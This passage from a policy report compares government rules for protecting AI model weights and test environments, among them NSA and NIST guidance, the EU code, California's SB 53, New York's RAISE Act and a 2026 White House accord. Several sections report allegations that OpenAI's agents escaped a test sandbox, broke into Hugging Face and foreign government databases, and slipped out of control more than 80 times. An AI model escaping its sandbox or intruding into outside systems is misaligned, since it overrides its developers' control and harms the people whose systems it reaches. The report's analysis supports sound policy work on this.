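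The guidance also recommends that only privileged users can reach the weights, under two-person control. This is an example of how to close a gap in a system's defences, not a rule for every operator. If the contractor runs a public model, two-person control can't keep the weights secret, but it can still stop an employee acting alone from tampering with them.

NSA (2024) announced the guidance as intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies that run AI built by others. It doesn't apply to a company that only sends requests to a hosted model, and it refers developers to the 2023 guidelines. The US government's clearest advice on two-person control was therefore written for customers, and the companies with the most valuable weights had to rely on vaguer guidance.

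NIST, the US standards institute, filled part of this gap in July 2024 with SP 800-218A, a supplement to its general secure software guide, written for AI developers. It calls for separate, protected development environments, least-privilege access to stored weights, and keeping weights apart from training data. It also suggests approval by several people and air-gapped environments for models that need more protection, but leaves developers to decide which models those are.

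### The unfinished NIST overlays

US agencies already use NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of specific controls that auditors can check. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays that would adapt the catalogue to AI, much as the draft SL5 standard does for the most heavily protected models. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five planned overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers.

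The developer overlay matters most for protecting weights, but NIST started with the overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline of that overlay, and it was still asking readers how the overlays should be structured and how technical they should be (NIST, 2026). In October it renamed the project to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The project page still offered only the concept paper and the outline at that point, so developers had no official overlay to adopt.

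An overlay wouldn't bind private companies by itself, but a government agency could make it binding through contracts by refusing to buy from developers that don't follow it.

### A licence to send weights abroad

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to control weights through export law. Its AI diffusion rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and made exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

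On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule mainly controlled where a company could send its weights, so it would have done little to stop an employee from copying them inside the country. Smuggling stolen weights abroad would also have broken export law, but the licence requirement may not have been much of a deterrent to someone already willing to steal them.

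### China's rule on training and inference

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Its requirements include isolating the training environment from the inference environment to prevent data leaks and improper access. Providers can do this physically, with separate machines, or logically, for example with separate accounts and network rules.

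This applies the idea of ISO/IEC 27002's control 8.31 to the boundary between an AI company's internal work and the public. However, training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers during training for a grader to score, and writing answers is inference. A sensible provider would draw the boundary around the machines that serve customers. The rule also wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's July incident, in which training and test runs shared a package service inside the research network.

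GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but a provider that ignores the standard risks not being allowed to launch. Before opening many kinds of service to the public, a provider must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and officials use the standard to judge the assessment.

### The EU's minimum

The EU's AI Act has a more general rule, which since August 2, 2025 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

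A code of practice from July 2025 describes what "adequate" could mean. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Under the code, each provider names the attackers its security should stop. The list must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code has no exception for sophisticated insiders like the one Anthropic wrote into its own policy in 2025.

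An appendix then sets objectives for unreleased weights. The provider keeps a register of every device and place that stores a copy, and prevents copying to devices it doesn't manage. It authorises only the people and software that need access, and reviews these permissions at least every six months. A security team examines any software interface that can reach the weights, and the provider hardens them, for instance with output limits. The code also covers sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. A provider may use a different measure from the one in the code if it achieves the same objective.

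Most of this concerns the provider's internal interfaces. For the public API, the code lists limiting access to vetted users at first as one possible safety measure. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their cybersecurity models in 2026. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits RAND's argument that secrecy matters less once similar models are public.

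The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power under the Act to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California asks for a plan

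California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its security duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun to. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of the operations needed is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion parameters reaches California's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens and the EU's after about 1.7 trillion. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs only 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below both, even if it learned much of what it knows from a stronger model's answers. California counts later fine-tuning by the developer, but its definition doesn't mention the computing used to train the stronger model.

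*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires each large developer to publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Another is the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The ten subjects don't include API keys, training data or the separation of test environments.

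The law doesn't define "unreleased" either. The word most naturally covers weights that the developer hasn't published. But a developer could argue that a model is released once customers can use it through an API, which would leave the weights of its main product outside the rule. That reading makes little sense for a law concerned with theft, but a clear definition would have ruled it out.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so under that part of the definition a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of an entire unreleased model if nobody was hurt.

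The break-in at Hugging Face probably didn't qualify under most of the definition either. Nobody has reported an injury, and the damage was apparently far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. The clause most likely to cover it concerns models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but that clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe and excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring it out.

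The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state does not send inspectors to check how the developer stores the weights. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the developer chooses them and decides what they examine.

### New York moves closer to California

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and directing companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that these provisions would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it.

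Amendments in 2026 repealed that text. Like SB 53, the replacement in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its purpose is to create more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what the required framework must contain. The item on cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights uses almost the same words as California's.

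The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, which summarises US bills. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and pay for supervision.

The main difference from California may prove to be a new office in New York's financial services department. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the office can write further rules. Those rules might make companies' security plans more specific, but they probably could not restore everything the amendments removed.

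### Publishing a plan or reaching a level

Suppose 400 employees of a large developer can read the weights of its next model. The developer could comply with a law that only required publication by publishing that number, but it would break a law that set a limit of 100, one of RAND's example figures for SL3.

SB 53 falls between these cases because the developer also has to follow its plan. A developer that promises to limit access to 100 people commits a violation if it gives access to 400, but if it promised only to limit access "as appropriate", the state would have trouble proving that 400 was too many. A company with a precise plan therefore takes a greater legal risk than one with a vague plan, even if its security is better.

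The developer can also change the plan. After a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the reasons to be good. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about the plan, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban makes it harder for a company to promise strong protection in public and provide something weaker, but it doesn't stop a company from openly promising little.

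Enforcement depends on how people interpret a company's own words. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

The EU code comes closer to setting a required level of protection. A provider has some choice about which attackers to plan for and which measures to use, but it can't avoid covering insiders or keeping a register of copies just by leaving them out of its published plan.

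### California sues over the test environment

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after an investigation that began in September. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that the public shares. These are much older kinds of law, and the lawsuit doesn't depend on a special rule for sandboxes.

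The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, but it removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and ran them in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own timeline, which includes an alert on June 27, supports at least part of this allegation.

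In its nuisance claim, the state argues that anyone with a computer on the internet has to bear the cost of protection against OpenAI's experiments. It describes other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into foreign government databases containing health information, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI can still contest these allegations, and the count of incidents depends on what counts as losing control.

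In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support its point about other laboratories. They may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they don't rebut the claim that it misled people about those precautions.

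The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

A court order could matter more than the money. The state has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. A judge who agreed would have to define adequate isolation, perhaps in more detail than any of the statutes do. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers' lawyers would read it carefully. A company could respond by publishing fewer promises about its security, although SB 53 limits this for large developers.

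### Auditors by the end of December

The federal government has relied on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to work with companies to protect American technology from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

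The accord at first had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

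The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. That could work well if the auditors help find gaps in the drafts. But nothing requires the six companies to adopt the same standards, so one might cap access to weights at 50 people and another at 500, and both could pass. The published commitments don't mention weights or test environments. Stan also notes that the audits have no completion deadline.

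In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) saw a large loophole in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the government required accreditation. The question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

### The texts compared

| Text | Access to weights | Separation of environments | API security | Whom it binds | Who checks |
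|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International guidelines, 2023 | Access controls, in research too | For sensitive code and data | Access controls, monitoring of queries | Nobody | Nobody |
| NSA guidance, 2024 | Privileged users, two-person control, isolated storage | Separate zone to inspect models, sandbox to run them | Login, permissions, minimal output | Nobody; written for operators | Experts the operator hires |
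| NIST SP 800-218A, 2024 | Least privilege, with stronger measures where needed | Separate development environments | Limits on use during development | Nobody by itself | Nobody by itself |
| NIST overlays, since 2025 | Developer overlay not yet published | Same | Same | Nobody by themselves | Nobody by themselves |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Licence to send weights abroad | None | None | Exporters, but withdrawn before they had to comply | Commerce Department |
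| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Prevention of improper access | Training apart from inference | Mainly checks on content | Voluntary in form, but used in registration | Cyberspace Administration |
| EU AI Act and code, 2025 | Register of copies, regular review of permissions | Sandboxes around models | Hardened interfaces to weights | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A published plan that the company must follow | No specific rule | No specific rule | Large frontier developers | Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue |
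| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | No specific rule | No specific rule | Large frontier developers | New state office |
| White House accord, 2026 | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors they hire |

### Fixed requirements or flexible ones

A fixed requirement is easier to audit. An auditor can count the names on an access list, or search a company's storage for copies missing from the register, and a second auditor should get the same result, which lets the public compare companies. If the rule is only that access must be "appropriate", the auditor has to rely on judgement or check whether the company followed its own plan.

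A fixed rule for everyone would also weaken Anthropic's main reason for only recommending SL4, which was that a careful company would bear the cost while its competitors went ahead without it. But the rule would have this effect only where the law applies. A US requirement wouldn't bind a developer in China, and a company might move some of its work to avoid an expensive rule.

The argument for flexible rules is that fixed numbers go out of date. Suppose a law limited outbound traffic so that a model stored at 16 bits per weight would take a year to steal. A thief who could compress the weights to 4 bits would need only three months, and the company would still be complying with the law. Official standards are also slow to change, as the NIST overlays show. Companies may also do no more than the legal minimum, or spend money on a required control that no longer works.

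Companies also warn that publishing security details helps attackers, which is true of some details more than others. A thief who knows that an alarm sounds when 5 gigabytes leave in a day can avoid it by taking only 4. Knowing that two people must approve each request is of little help, and the thief would soon find that out anyway. A company could therefore publish which attackers it plans for, how many people can reach the weights and when outsiders last tested its defences, while keeping alarm thresholds and network plans private.

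SB 53 allows this kind of division. A developer can redact details to protect its security, trade secrets or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of information is missing and why, where it can do so safely. It must keep the full version for five years, but the publication rules don't require it to show that version to the state routinely. If they did, the state would have to guard every developer's security plans. The law already requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to developers' confidential risk summaries to staff who need them.

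Lawmakers could also set the required result and let companies choose the method. For example, a law might require a company's security to stop an outside team with one employee's credentials from copying the weights within a month, which is close to RAND's test for SL3. Companies could then replace an outdated control without waiting for a new law, and the public could still compare results. A company that picked its own testers could hire weak ones, so a regulator would need to approve the team and see its full report.
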